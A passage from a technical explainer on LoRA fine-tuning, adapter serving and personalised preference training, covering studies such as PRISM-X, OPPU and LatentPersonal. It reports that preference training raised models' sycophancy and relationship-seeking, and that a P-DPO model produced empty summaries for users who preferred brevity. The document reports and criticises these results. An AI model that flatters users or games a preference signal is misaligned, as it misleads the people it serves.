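| Models | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, base versions | 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to reason | Qwen3 8B, base version |
| Learning rate | best of several for each condition | the same for all methods | the same for all ranks |
| Schedule | constant | constant | warm-up, then gradual decrease |
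| Rank 1 | matches full fine-tuning | no better than the untrained model | as good as full fine-tuning |
| Highest ranks | match full fine-tuning | rank 32 slightly below full fine-tuning | collapse from rank 128 |

The base models differ too, which may matter as much as the settings. Kazakov and Javat also trained Llama 3.1 8B on their hard problems, and its best LoRA score was 2.7%. A model that almost never solves a problem gets almost no reward to learn from, whatever the training method.

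The evidence against using rank 1 with mathematics rewards is therefore weak, because it comes from the study with the most doubtful learning rate. There is stronger evidence against very high ranks, though it is limited to one training recipe. A preference module is unlikely to need a rank near 128 anyway.

### How much of the gap is the learning rate?

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They then tuned it for plain LoRA and nine variants, on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The best scores of all ten methods were within 1 to 2% of each other. Some variants worked best at a tenth of plain LoRA's rate, so a comparison at one shared rate could have favored either plain LoRA or the variant, depending on the rate chosen.

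They trace these differences partly to curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Where it bends sharply, a large step overshoots the lowest point, so training needs a lower learning rate. Some variants start where the curvature is much sharper than it is at plain LoRA's starting point.

In the cleanest test of LoRA against full fine-tuning, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026), Alderete, Betageri and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. They ran each method with 15 random seeds and decided beforehand to count the methods as equal only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 2 points of zero. This criterion matters because a test that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one.

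The first comparison used customary learning rates of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. The interval for the gap ran from 1.2 to 3.0 points, so full fine-tuning was ahead, but the gap could have been smaller or larger than the 2-point margin.

Alderete and colleagues then tried six learning rates for each method on separate data. Both did best at a quarter of the customary rate. The higher rate had lowered full fine-tuning's score by only 0.2 points, but LoRA's by 3.4. When they repeated the test with the better rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The interval for the difference now ran from a 0.75-point lead for LoRA to an exact tie, well inside the margin. LoRA's scores also varied much less between runs than before.

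The two customary learning rates already differed by a factor of ten, and so did the two better ones, so following the tenfold rule is not enough if the starting rate is wrong. The customary rate may have been too high for LoRA because this implementation multiplied BA by 16, whereas the usual α/r would have given 4.

They did not retune the rates for a second model, which generates text one token at a time, and full fine-tuning stayed 2.7 points ahead on that model. The gap disappeared when the training data included a one-sentence reason after each verdict. LoRA gained 4.0 points from the reasons but did not improve with meaningless sentences of the same length.

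#### A small model where full fine-tuning won

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA under DPO. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. The model was right 90.05% of the time with full fine-tuning and 88.48% with LoRA.

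The comparison favored full fine-tuning. Feng and Yang tuned the DPO settings only for full fine-tuning, then reused them, including a learning rate of 0.000005, in later runs. By the tenfold rule, LoRA should have had a rate of 0.00005. They also don't state which matrices LoRA covered, and they ran each setting once. The preference pairs were unusual too, because the preferred answer was the correct label and the other was the wrong one, and nobody had chosen between two written replies.

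Still, the result fits Google's finding that LoRA does relatively worse in small models. In Feng and Yang's supervised training, where LoRA had a higher learning rate, it also trailed full fine-tuning by about 3 points after three passes through the data. Full fine-tuning may be preferable for a very small base model, where it also needs few computing resources.

#### Back to preferences

In a more relevant test, *BA-DPO* (2026) measured how strongly DPO amplifies a bias and how well a correction removes it. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on both measures, to within the variation between random seeds, when trained at ten times the learning rate. The LoRA modules had rank 32 and covered every linear layer, as Thinking Machines Lab recommend.

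The evidence suggests that LoRA on all layers, with a learning rate chosen by trial, usually matches full fine-tuning on datasets of the size people use for preferences. Direct evidence from preference training is more limited than evidence from mathematics and classification, and nobody has yet published a test on human choices as careful as the one by Alderete and colleagues. For the reader's few hundred pairs, rank 8 on all matrices should be ample, and trying three or four learning rates would be more useful than trying several ranks. Two methods that score equally on the intended task may still have different side effects, which need separate tests.

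### Two-thirds of the arithmetic

Training a module skips one large calculation. Take a square matrix W with N rows and N columns. For each token, full fine-tuning does three things with it:

1. It multiplies the input x by W to get the output, which takes N² multiplications.
2. It multiplies the error g at the output by Wᵀ, to pass the error back to earlier layers. This takes another N².
3. It computes gxᵀ, the correction to W itself, which takes N² more.

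LoRA needs the first two steps but not the third, because W doesn't change. Instead it goes through all three steps for the thin matrices A and B, which have N × r entries each, and this takes 6Nr multiplications. The ratio of LoRA's arithmetic to that of full fine-tuning is therefore:

(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N

With a width of 4,096, LoRA uses 67.1% of the compute of full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 79.2% at rank 256. Its compute advantage would disappear at about rank 683. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, rounds the figure to 67%.

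The calculation leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which takes the same compute for both methods and grows with the length of the text. DPO's pass through the reference policy adds another N² for both methods and makes the ratio about three-quarters, unless the engineer has stored the reference's log-probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating answers, which LoRA doesn't speed up.

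A ratio of two-thirds would make training 1.5 times as fast, which roughly agrees with measured times. Sidahmed and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.15 to 1.9 for reward models, where all the time is spent on learning, and 1.05 to 1.3 for reinforcement learning, where their timing also included writing and scoring answers.

Feng and Yang saw no saving in time. They attribute this to their speed being limited by arithmetic rather than memory. But a method that does less arithmetic should help most in that situation. It seems likelier that the overhead of running many tiny extra operations cancelled the gain in such a small model.

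### Memory for training

LoRA saves more memory than time, mainly because Adam keeps its running averages only for the module. In full fine-tuning with DPO, the learning rate is so low that many updates are smaller than the gaps between neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so they are lost in rounding. The full fine-tuning runs in *BA-DPO* therefore stored the weights as 32-bit numbers, which take twice the space. The LoRA runs needed 32-bit numbers only for the module.

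With LoRA, DPO on Llama 3.1 8B took 7 to 9 hours for 1,000 steps and used at most 21.5 gigabytes of memory, 16 of them for the model's weights. Full fine-tuning would need about 128 gigabytes, which requires a server with several graphics cards instead of a single good one.

Adapters save a smaller share of memory when other things also take up memory. In Google's experiments, they saved up to 50% for reward models, according to the paper's summary, though one entry in the detailed results implies 57%. They saved 27% for reinforcement learning, which also has to hold a reward model and a reference model. In *SRPO* (2026), rank-128 LoRA used 34% of the memory of full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. It reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a competition of 30 problems, a gap of less than one problem.

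### Storing a million preferences

Suppose a company keeps a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of a million users and stores each parameter in two bytes. The storage sizes follow from the parameter counts given earlier.

| What the company stores per user | Size for one user | Size for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 10 tokens | 82 kilobytes | 82 gigabytes |
| Prefix, 10 positions | 1.3 megabytes | 1.3 terabytes |
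| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 5.2 megabytes | 5.2 terabytes |
| LoRA, rank 8, all matrices | 42 megabytes | 42 terabytes |
| Full copy of the model | 16 gigabytes | 16 petabytes |

The modules also need one shared copy of the base model, which adds 16 gigabytes. A million soft prompts would fit on a laptop's disk, a million LoRA modules would fill a few large drives, and a million full copies would need a data centre's storage system. If rank 1 is enough for one person's taste, LoRA's total drops by a factor of eight.

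Training would probably cost the company more than storing the modules, and storage at rank 8 is clearly not an obstacle. If each module took 25 to 40 minutes to train, as Kim's did, a million would take 420,000 to 670,000 processor-hours. The actual figure might be much lower, because one person's data would often be smaller than Kim's 8,062 prompts.

### How one server runs many adapters

A processor's fast memory can't hold 42 terabytes of modules, so the server keeps only those in use there and fetches others when their owners send a request. An 80-gigabyte processor would have room for about 1,500 rank-8 modules alongside the base model, but it must also store each conversation's keys and values. One rank-8 module takes up as much memory as 320 tokens of conversation.

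To use the processor well, the server answers many requests together. At each step it produces one token for every request in the batch. It reads a weight matrix from memory once and applies it to all of them, which is much faster than reading it again for each user. With LoRA, a step through one matrix goes like this:

1. The server multiplies all the requests' vectors by the shared matrix W in a single operation.
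2. It groups the requests by module and multiplies each group by its own A, which reduces every vector to r numbers.
3. It multiplies each group's short vectors by the matching B and adds the results to the output of W.

Li and colleagues point out in their overview of LoRA that different users' modules can't be included in the one large multiplication. The extra work involves little arithmetic, but it consists of many small operations, which are slow to start and coordinate.

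*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) measured this cost on vLLM with a batch of 256 requests. On Mistral 7B, a step took 35.7 milliseconds when the requests used 8 different modules and 80.0 milliseconds when they used 128. Each user's answer slowed from 28 tokens per second to 12.5, which is still faster than most people read. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the time per step rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds.

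Part of this slowdown is avoidable. For each module, vLLM sets aside enough processor blocks for the whole batch, even if only two requests use that module. With 16 requests to a block, 128 modules would get 2,048 blocks when 128 would be enough. The surplus blocks do no work, but starting them takes time. Matching the number of blocks more closely to the requests cut the time for the LoRA operations by about 28%.

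### What merging gives up

Merging removes all of this extra work, but users with different preferences then need different matrices, so the server can no longer process their requests in the same multiplication. It would also have to keep every merged model in memory, which takes about 2 terabytes for 128 users of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 21 gigabytes for one base model and 128 rank-8 modules.

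Merging can also damage the preference. Many servers now store weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which allow only certain values. If neighbouring values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.3 with an update of 0.02 rounds back to 0.3. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) explains that merging changes only those weights whose update exceeds half the distance between permitted values, so a weak preference, whose updates are small, can disappear entirely.

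Leaving the module separate avoids this loss but slows the model, even for a single user. Tran and Yu found that one rank-64 module delayed a single request on Qwen3 8B by 16% with 16-bit weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights. The percentage rises because smaller weights speed up the base model but not the module. Their software overlaps the module's work with the base model's and reduces the time per token by up to 24% compared with vLLM's fastest setting.

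A company that wants the same safety standard for all its users should therefore merge, provided its weights are precise enough.

*LoRazor* also tests having the server drop a module partway through an answer and let the base model finish alone. Together with the better use of blocks, this let the server handle up to three times as many requests. Across tests in mathematics, database queries, medicine and science, accuracy fell by an average of 2.9% relative to using the modules throughout. On medical questions, the 3-billion-parameter model lost only 0.6 points when the server dropped the module after a single token, but dropping the module early reduced accuracy more on school mathematics and science questions.

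The idea might work for the reader's unwanted compliments, since they come in the first sentence. It could fail for her wish about length, because the base model might return to its usual length once it continues without the adapter. It would be riskier still for a safety module, because an answer that starts harmlessly can turn dangerous later.

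## Can one frozen model serve many people's preferences?

A company with one frozen base model and a million users can train a single module on everyone's preference pairs or a separate module for each user. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) sort methods by this choice in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*. They write that a shared module limits how closely a model can fit one person, while separate modules use more computation and storage and can't learn from one another. Several newer methods combine the two, with a large trained part that all users share and a small part for each user.

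### Pooled training as a vote

Suppose ten people compare the same two answers. Seven pick the padded one and three pick the blunt one. A reward model that doesn't know who is choosing has to give a single probability p that a person picks the padded answer. Its average loss is:

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest at p = 0.7, so the model learns the vote share. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* proves that the same is true for any pair if the reward model is flexible enough to fit the data exactly.

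Training the policy then exaggerates the majority's preference. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Under the formula behind DPO, training multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the blunt one by e^(0.85/β), which is 5.4 for β = 0.5 and about 4,800 for β = 0.1. If the reference policy wrote both answers equally often, the trained model would choose the padded one 84% of the time with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1 it would choose the padded one practically always, so the three people who prefer the blunt answer would almost never see it.

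A second proof in the same paper concerns who loses most. Suppose people in the majority pick the padded answer 90% of the time and people in the minority pick it 10% of the time. The pooled prediction is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

| Majority's share of people | Pooled prediction | Error for the majority | Error for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40 points | 40 points |
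| 70% | 66% | 24 points | 56 points |
| 90% | 82% | 8 points | 72 points |

The rarer a taste is, the worse the pooled model predicts it.

Voting does no harm where people agree, as most do about factual accuracy. Real data also rarely contain the same pair judged by ten people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues point out in *PRISM-X* (2026) that people with different tastes tend to ask different questions, so a pooled model can learn which kind of answer suits which kind of question. If the people who ask about tax law mostly want detail, the model can give detail on tax law without knowing who is asking. This doesn't help when two people ask the same question and want different answers.

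### A soft prompt mixed from shared parts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's choices. Personalised RLHF (P-RLHF) also gives the model information about who is asking, using a lookup table that turns each user's account number into a soft prompt.

In the simplest version, each user's soft prompt is a common soft prompt plus a personal offset. With 10 soft tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, the offset has 40,960 numbers, and a person who has made only a few choices provides little data for training them. Another version mixes each soft prompt from shared components:

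e = V·w

V holds K components, each a complete soft prompt, and w holds the user's K weights. PRISM-X used K = 10 and 10 tokens per component, so V has 10 × 10 × 4,096 = 409,600 numbers, which all users share. Each user adds only the 10 weights in w. For 1,500 people, the total is about 425,000 numbers, compared with 61 million for separate soft prompts.

To get this saving, every soft prompt has to be a mixture of the same ten components. If hardly anyone in the training data minded flattery, the components may not represent that dislike, and then no choice of ten weights can give the reader what she wants.

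### A loss with two terms

P-DPO, the version of DPO for this setup, computes the loss for each pair twice, once with the user's own soft prompt and once with a generic one that stands for an unknown user:

loss = −α log σ(m_user) − (1 − α) log σ(m_generic)

Both margins, m_user and m_generic, are ordinary DPO margins against the same reference policy. The constant α balances the two terms, and PRISM-X used 0.5. People not in the training data get the generic soft prompt.

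In the ten-voter example, the generic term includes everyone's pairs, so the seven voters who prefer the padded answer and the three who prefer the blunt one push the margin in opposite directions. Each pair pushes in proportion to its gradient weight, and the pushes cancel when the margin favours the padded answer by 0.85. At that margin, the three blunt pairs have a weight of 0.7 each and the seven padded pairs 0.3 each, so both sides total 2.1. The generic soft prompt therefore learns the seven-to-three split in the vote.

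The user-specific term has no such opposition. If the reader always picks the blunt answer, her own pairs keep pushing the margin in the same direction, though more and more weakly. Only the components and any other parameters she shares with other users limit it.

In an experiment with simulated preferences, researchers took the ten workers who had compared the most summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their choices, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. After P-DPO with personal offsets, the model wrote long summaries for the seven. For the other three, it ended each answer immediately without writing anything, although the training data contained no empty answers. The generic soft prompt gave summaries about as long as those from ordinary DPO.

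The paper counts the empty answers as a success, since someone who always prefers the shorter answer would like an empty one best. The soft prompts did separate two opposed groups, but nobody wants an empty summary. The training data for a brevity module should include pairs in which the shorter answer loses because it is too short.

In a second simulation, GPT-4 chose between answers according to six profiles, such as preferring concise or unfriendly replies. P-DPO won 91% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and 70% against the original model with the preference written into its prompt. GPT-4 also judged the comparisons, so learning GPT-4's interpretation of the profiles helped a model win.

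A third test used real choices from PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. GPT-4o played the role of each person and compared answers from P-DPO and ordinary DPO. The P-DPO models won 62% to 66% of the comparisons. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because they are based on only 76 samples from 20 people and count every tie as a win for both sides. Ten of the 20 people were not in the training data, so the model had no personal soft prompt for them.

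### PRISM-X: asking the same people two years later

In September 2025, 530 of the PRISM participants, from 52 countries, came back to try models trained on their own earlier ratings. Each of them compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, in Meta's version for following instructions.
- The pooled model added a rank-8 LoRA module, trained with DPO on all the PRISM participants' choices.
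- The personalised model had a LoRA module of the same kind, trained together with the user soft prompts by P-DPO.
- The prompted model was Llama with a written description of the participant. Some participants got the 8-billion-parameter version and others the 70-billion one. The description contained either basic facts such as age and employment, or those facts plus the participant's own statement of preferences and a profile that GPT-4o had written from the 2023 data.

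Each participant did four rounds. They typed an opening message, saw one answer from each model and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a week's subscription.

| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base | Length of first answer |
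|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

Training on preferences clearly helped, even after two years in which the participants had come to use chatbots much more. Their stated preferences had changed little, and 92% agreed that what they wrote in 2023 still described what they wanted.

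One of the four rounds was about emotional wellbeing, a subject the original study had not assigned. The trained models' lead over the base model in that round did not differ significantly from their lead in the other rounds. The gain therefore wasn't limited to the three kinds of conversation in the training data, though the models had learned from these same participants.

#### The gap between personalised and pooled

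The personalised model came first on every measure, but its lead over the pooled model was small. For the first choice, the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the final rankings, the personalised model beat the pooled one in an estimated 51% of pairings (interval 49% to 53%). Only the 100-point ratings showed a significant difference, of about 1.5 points.

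Even that difference depends on how one handles technical failures. The models failed to produce an answer at some point in 6.7% of conversations, and the pooled model failed most often. A failure on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues repeated the analysis with different ways of handling these failures:

| Treatment of failures | Personalised, compared with base | Pooled, compared with base | Gap |
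|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | +6.3 | +2.3 | 4.0 |
| Adjust for them statistically (main result) | +5.8 | +4.3 | 1.5 |
| Drop the failed conversations | +6.2 | +5.3 | 0.9 |
| Drop every round with a failure | +6.2 | +5.6 | 0.7 |
| Drop every participant who met a failure | +6.2 | +5.8 | 0.4 |

The gap between the personalised and pooled models shrinks under stricter treatments, because the pooled model's lead over the base rises while the personalised model's lead hardly changes. First choices are steadier, and the personalised model keeps a similar advantage in them under the strict treatments. The individual soft prompts probably helped a little, and pooled training seems to have provided between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the rise in ratings.

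#### Longer answers and more flattery

All four models had instructions to write about 50 words, but the two trained models wrote longer answers than the others, and participants preferred longer ones. Every extra 100 characters in the first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant lead over the base on all three main measures, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. They take this as evidence that the individual soft prompts do something besides lengthening answers. The result suggests this, but the analysis compares each model with the base and doesn't test the personalised and pooled models against each other.

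Length also explains much of the prompted model's poor result, because its answers were the shortest. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise the prompts and that prompting probably works better on leading models. Earlier work by Krishnan and colleagues supports this caution, since their written specifications did as well as a LoRA module when each was compared with the unmodified model.

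Another argument for soft prompts is that they are shorter than written descriptions. The personal soft prompt took up 10 positions, while the written descriptions took 175 tokens for the basic facts and 581 with the fuller profile. Average ratings were 65 for the soft prompt, 52 for the basic facts and 59 for the fuller profile. The difference in length matters less than it might appear, because a server can store and reuse the keys and values of a fixed description, just as it can for a soft prompt. The token counts also exclude the computation needed to train the soft prompt.

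GPT-5.4 scored the models' answers for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Training on preferences raised sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking (a model presenting itself as a friend) by 0.63 points. It also made answers more specific. Participants gave higher ratings to answers that showed more of these traits. With length held constant, one more point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and one more point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher.

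These scores compare both trained models with the two untrained ones, so they don't show whether personal soft prompts make flattery worse than pooled training does. They do suggest that people on average gave higher ratings to the flattery our reader wants to avoid.

### What simulated users got wrong

Kirk and colleagues also ran the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics and self-described values and wishes. In one version, GPT-4o read the four real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held the conversations itself.

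When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same order as people did. Their ranking from reading the real conversations differed only in that the two trained models were swapped.

The simulations did much worse with individuals. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32% when it held its own, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants were not perfectly consistent either, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69% of the time, which is still far above either simulation.

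List position strongly affected how the simulated users ranked the models. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model in the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, although the order was random. In their conversations, they also agreed with the assistant far more than people did, wrote polished prose and chose safe subjects such as remote work, while real participants also brought up abortion and immigration.

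These failures matter most for methods that claim to fit individuals. A simulation can indicate which model people will like best on average, but it is poor evidence that a model has learned one person's taste. However, the failures don't fully explain why P-DPO won more than 60% of GPT-4o's earlier comparisons, because the simulated users in PRISM-X also found little difference between the personalised and pooled models. The small sample and the double counting of ties probably contributed to that earlier result.

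### A separate LoRA module for each user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained a complete LoRA module for each person. They call the method OPPU, for One PEFT Per User, where PEFT means parameter-efficient fine-tuning. They first taught Llama 2 7B the task with data from other users and merged the learned weights into the model. Then they froze the merged model and trained a personal module on each user's own history.

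OPPU trains the module to predict what the person wrote or chose before, such as a journalist's headlines or the tags someone gave to films, instead of training it on comparisons. The tests came from LaMP, a benchmark of such tasks, and used the 100 people with the longest histories in each task. The obvious alternative is retrieval, in which software searches the person's history for the most relevant item and adds it to the prompt. Word overlap in the table measures how similar the model's text is to what the person actually wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1.

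| Task | Neither | One retrieved item | OPPU | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, accuracy | 47.8% | 58.7% | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| News categories, accuracy | 78.7% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Citations, accuracy | 65.9% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| Product ratings, average error | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.196 |
| News headlines, word overlap | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| Scholarly titles, word overlap | 0.476 | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.522 |
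| Tweets, word overlap | 0.527 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

The module always beats the model without personalisation, but in several tasks retrieving a single item works about as well or better. Adding the module to retrieval improves results by about 2.5% on average across all tasks. Some of the tests are small, and OPPU's 2.4-point lead on citations amounts to three answers out of 123.

A personal module is most useful when a person's history contains nothing similar to the new question. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the 100 least relevant items in each history. On scholarly titles, retrieval scored 0.475 for word overlap, no better than the unpersonalised model, while OPPU scored 0.493. The module had apparently learned each person's general way of phrasing titles.

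The paper also tested other kinds of module. LoRA usually did best, then (IA)³, which trains factors that scale the model's internal values, then soft prompts. The paper attributes this order to the number of trained parameters, but by its own figures (IA)³ trains six times as many as LoRA.

In *CARD*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested OPPU on the newer Qwen3 8B, with less favourable results. Word overlap rose only from 0.146 to 0.152 on headlines and from 0.425 to 0.426 on scholarly titles. Of six writing tasks, only abstracts improved clearly, from 0.331 to 0.382. One possible reason is that the original study selected people with unusually long histories. A personal LoRA module has many numbers to train, and most people supply little data.

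### Building a module from other people's pieces

If tastes overlap, a new user might not need any training. In *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024), a method called PER-PCS assembles a personal LoRA module from parts of other people's:

1. About 50 users with varied histories agree to share, and each gets a LoRA module trained as in OPPU.
2. The software splits these modules into pieces. A piece is the pair of matrices A and B for one weight matrix.
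3. Each piece gets a gate, a short-trained vector that indicates which internal vectors the piece suits.
4. The software runs a new user's history through the model. At each layer it picks the pieces whose gates best match the internal vectors and averages them, giving better matches more weight.

The new user's file contains only each chosen piece's ID number and weight. This method took about 38 times less storage and 7 times less time than OPPU, which needed about 20 minutes of training and 17 megabytes per user for product ratings.

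PER-PCS averaged 99.3% of OPPU's performance on the classification tasks, which here include product ratings. It did worse on film tags, getting 41.0% right compared with 46.3% for OPPU and 34.0% for the unpersonalised model, but a better result on citations offset this in the average. The two methods were practically equal on product ratings and headlines.

Personal modules do seem to contain something personal, even though pieces from strangers' modules work nearly as well. Borrowing the most suitable person's complete module gave 33.6% on film tags, slightly worse than no personalisation. Other people's modules were useful only after the software had chosen and mixed the pieces for the particular user.

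### A few numbers between A and B

LatentPersonal, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, goes further and shares all the matrices. It trains the rows of A and the columns of B on many users together and then adjusts the strength of each row-column pair for the individual:

ΔW = B diag(z) A

The vector z has one number for each pair. A value of 2 doubles the pair's effect, 0 switches it off and −1 reverses it. At rank 8, eight numbers would describe a user. This is the same idea as the ten weights in P-RLHF, applied inside the layers instead of at the input.

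A small encoder network reads a few examples from the user and computes z directly, so adding a new user requires no training. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder by giving it some of a person's examples and testing the resulting model on other examples from the same person. A penalty limits how much information z can carry, so z has to leave out the details of particular conversations.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with four datasets, including PRISM. The table shows their score for how well the content suits the user, where higher is better:

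| Method | PRISM, 1 example | PRISM, 8 examples | HiCUPID, 1 example | HiCUPID, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples placed in the prompt | 4.11 | 5.84 | 3.85 | 5.52 |
| LoRA trained on the examples | 4.05 | 5.23 | 5.57 | 6.26 |
| LatentPersonal | 4.28 | 5.79 | 5.95 | 6.24 |

LatentPersonal leads most clearly when it has one example. With eight, placing the examples in the prompt works slightly better than LatentPersonal on PRISM, and ordinary LoRA works slightly better on HiCUPID, a benchmark for personal assistants. Chen and colleagues found that computing z from one example took 0.02 seconds, while training LoRA on it took 0.37 seconds.

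Much of the improvement probably comes from the shared matrices. On HiCUPID, word overlap with the target answers rose from 0.161 for the base model to 0.416 with one example, and stayed at 0.416 with eight. If z accounted for most of that rise, seven more examples of a person's taste should have raised the overlap further. Training seems to have fitted the shared matrices to what good answers in this dataset have in common.

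Still, z contains some information specific to each person. When Chen and colleagues replaced a person's vector with someone else's, or with the average of everyone's, the results got worse. This swap tests personalisation better than a comparison with an untrained model does, because the shared training is the same whichever vector is used.

### Imitating a person is not the same as pleasing one

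These methods learn from different kinds of evidence:

| Method | Personal part | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | 10 weights in PRISM-X | The person's choices between answers |
| OPPU | A complete LoRA module | The person's past writing or labels |
| PER-PCS | A list of borrowed pieces with weights | The person's past writing or labels |
| LatentPersonal | One number per LoRA pair | Example answers that suit the person |
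| CARD | A small vector, plus a LoRA module for a group of similar users | The person's writing, paired with the model's attempt |

Only P-DPO uses real comparisons between responses. The other methods mostly learn to reproduce text, which suits an assistant that drafts a user's emails but can be wrong for one that answers her questions. She may write long, courteous messages and still want short, blunt replies, and a module trained on her messages would learn the opposite of what she wants. Imitation also gives the model no examples of what she dislikes.

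CARD turns a person's writing into preference pairs without asking anyone to choose. It treats the person's own text as the preferred answer and the text generated by the group's module for the same task as the rejected one. Both texts cover the same subject, so training should pick up mainly style. Removing the personal vector lowered word overlap on headlines from 0.218 to 0.148, about the level of the unpersonalised model, while removing the group module lowered it only to 0.207.

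This evidence for individual modules is weaker than it looks, because in every pair a human wrote the preferred text and a model wrote the other. Training may therefore have taught the software to write more like people in general. The personal vectors act through matrices that all users share, so removing the vectors also removes this general effect. The group module alone also raised human judges' scores by 70% to 94% over no personalisation, though it had barely changed the word-overlap scores.

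### How much does the individual part add?

PRISM-X is the best evidence on this question, because the people who made the choices also judged the results. It suggests that the individual part adds little on average to training on a large and varied group. Several features of the experiment could have made the gap smaller than it would be elsewhere:

- The participants had supplied little data. PRISM has about 18 conversational turns per person, far fewer than the few hundred pairs our reader might collect.
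- The personal part was small and may not have learned much. The paper lists a single learning rate, 0.00005, for one pass through the data. That is far below the rate Lester and colleagues used for soft prompts, though their optimiser was different.
- All the models had the same instruction to write about 50 words. Length is one of the plainest ways in which tastes differ, and the instruction left little room for it.

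An average can also hide a large benefit for a few people. If the voting argument is right, someone with common tastes gains almost nothing from a personal module, while someone with rare tastes gains a lot. If one participant in ten had gained 10 points and the rest nothing, the average gap would have been 1 point, which is within the range PRISM-X found. A better test would check whether the people whose earlier choices disagreed most with the pooled model gained more than the others.

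For a company, pooled training on a diverse group is therefore the sensible first step. Adding personal weights takes little extra effort if the company already collects comparisons from each user. Participants seemed comfortable with that kind of data, and found it much more acceptable for a model to learn from their ratings or written wishes than from their demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

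The reader's case is different because her two wishes go against what most people reward. Pooled training made answers longer and more flattering, so a shared module would probably serve her worse than the base model does. She has more to gain from her own module than the average participant did, provided it works better than her written instruction.

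## Can modules for different preferences be combined?

A company may have one module that makes a chatbot more helpful and another that makes it more cautious. One customer might want a balance of 70% helpfulness and 30% caution, while a school might want the reverse. The company would like to set this balance while the model is in use, without further training.

A developer could train a separate module for each balance between preferences, but the training time adds up. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained Llama 2 7B for eleven balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, which took 102 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor. Adding a third goal would multiply the number of balances.

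### Measuring a trade-off

Suppose one setting of a model scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for caution, a second scores 0.7 on both, and a third scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.9 for caution. All three lie on the trade-off frontier, or Pareto front, because no available setting scores higher than any of them on one goal without scoring lower on the other. A setting that scores 0.6 on both is not on the frontier, because the second setting scores higher on both.

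Hypervolume summarizes a frontier as one number. With two goals, it is the combined area covered by rectangles drawn from a reference point, here zero on both scores, to each result. The three settings cover an area of 0.65, which would be 0.56 without the middle setting.

The number depends on the units and the reference point, so it can only be compared within one experiment. It also doesn't show whether turning the dial changes the scores. A fixed model that scores 0.8 on both preferences would cover 0.64, almost as much as the three settings, even though it can't be adjusted. It therefore helps to check the span too, which is how far each score moves between the lowest and highest settings.

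### Averaging modules trained separately

Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, trains one model per goal and averages their weights in the requested proportions. With LoRA modules and a balance of 70 to 30, this gives:

W′ = W + (α/r)(0.7 B₁A₁ + 0.3 B₂A₂)

This formula averages the products BA. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately gives something else:

(0.7B₁ + 0.3B₂)(0.7A₁ + 0.3A₂) = 0.49 B₁A₁ + 0.09 B₂A₂ + 0.21 B₁A₂ + 0.21 B₂A₁

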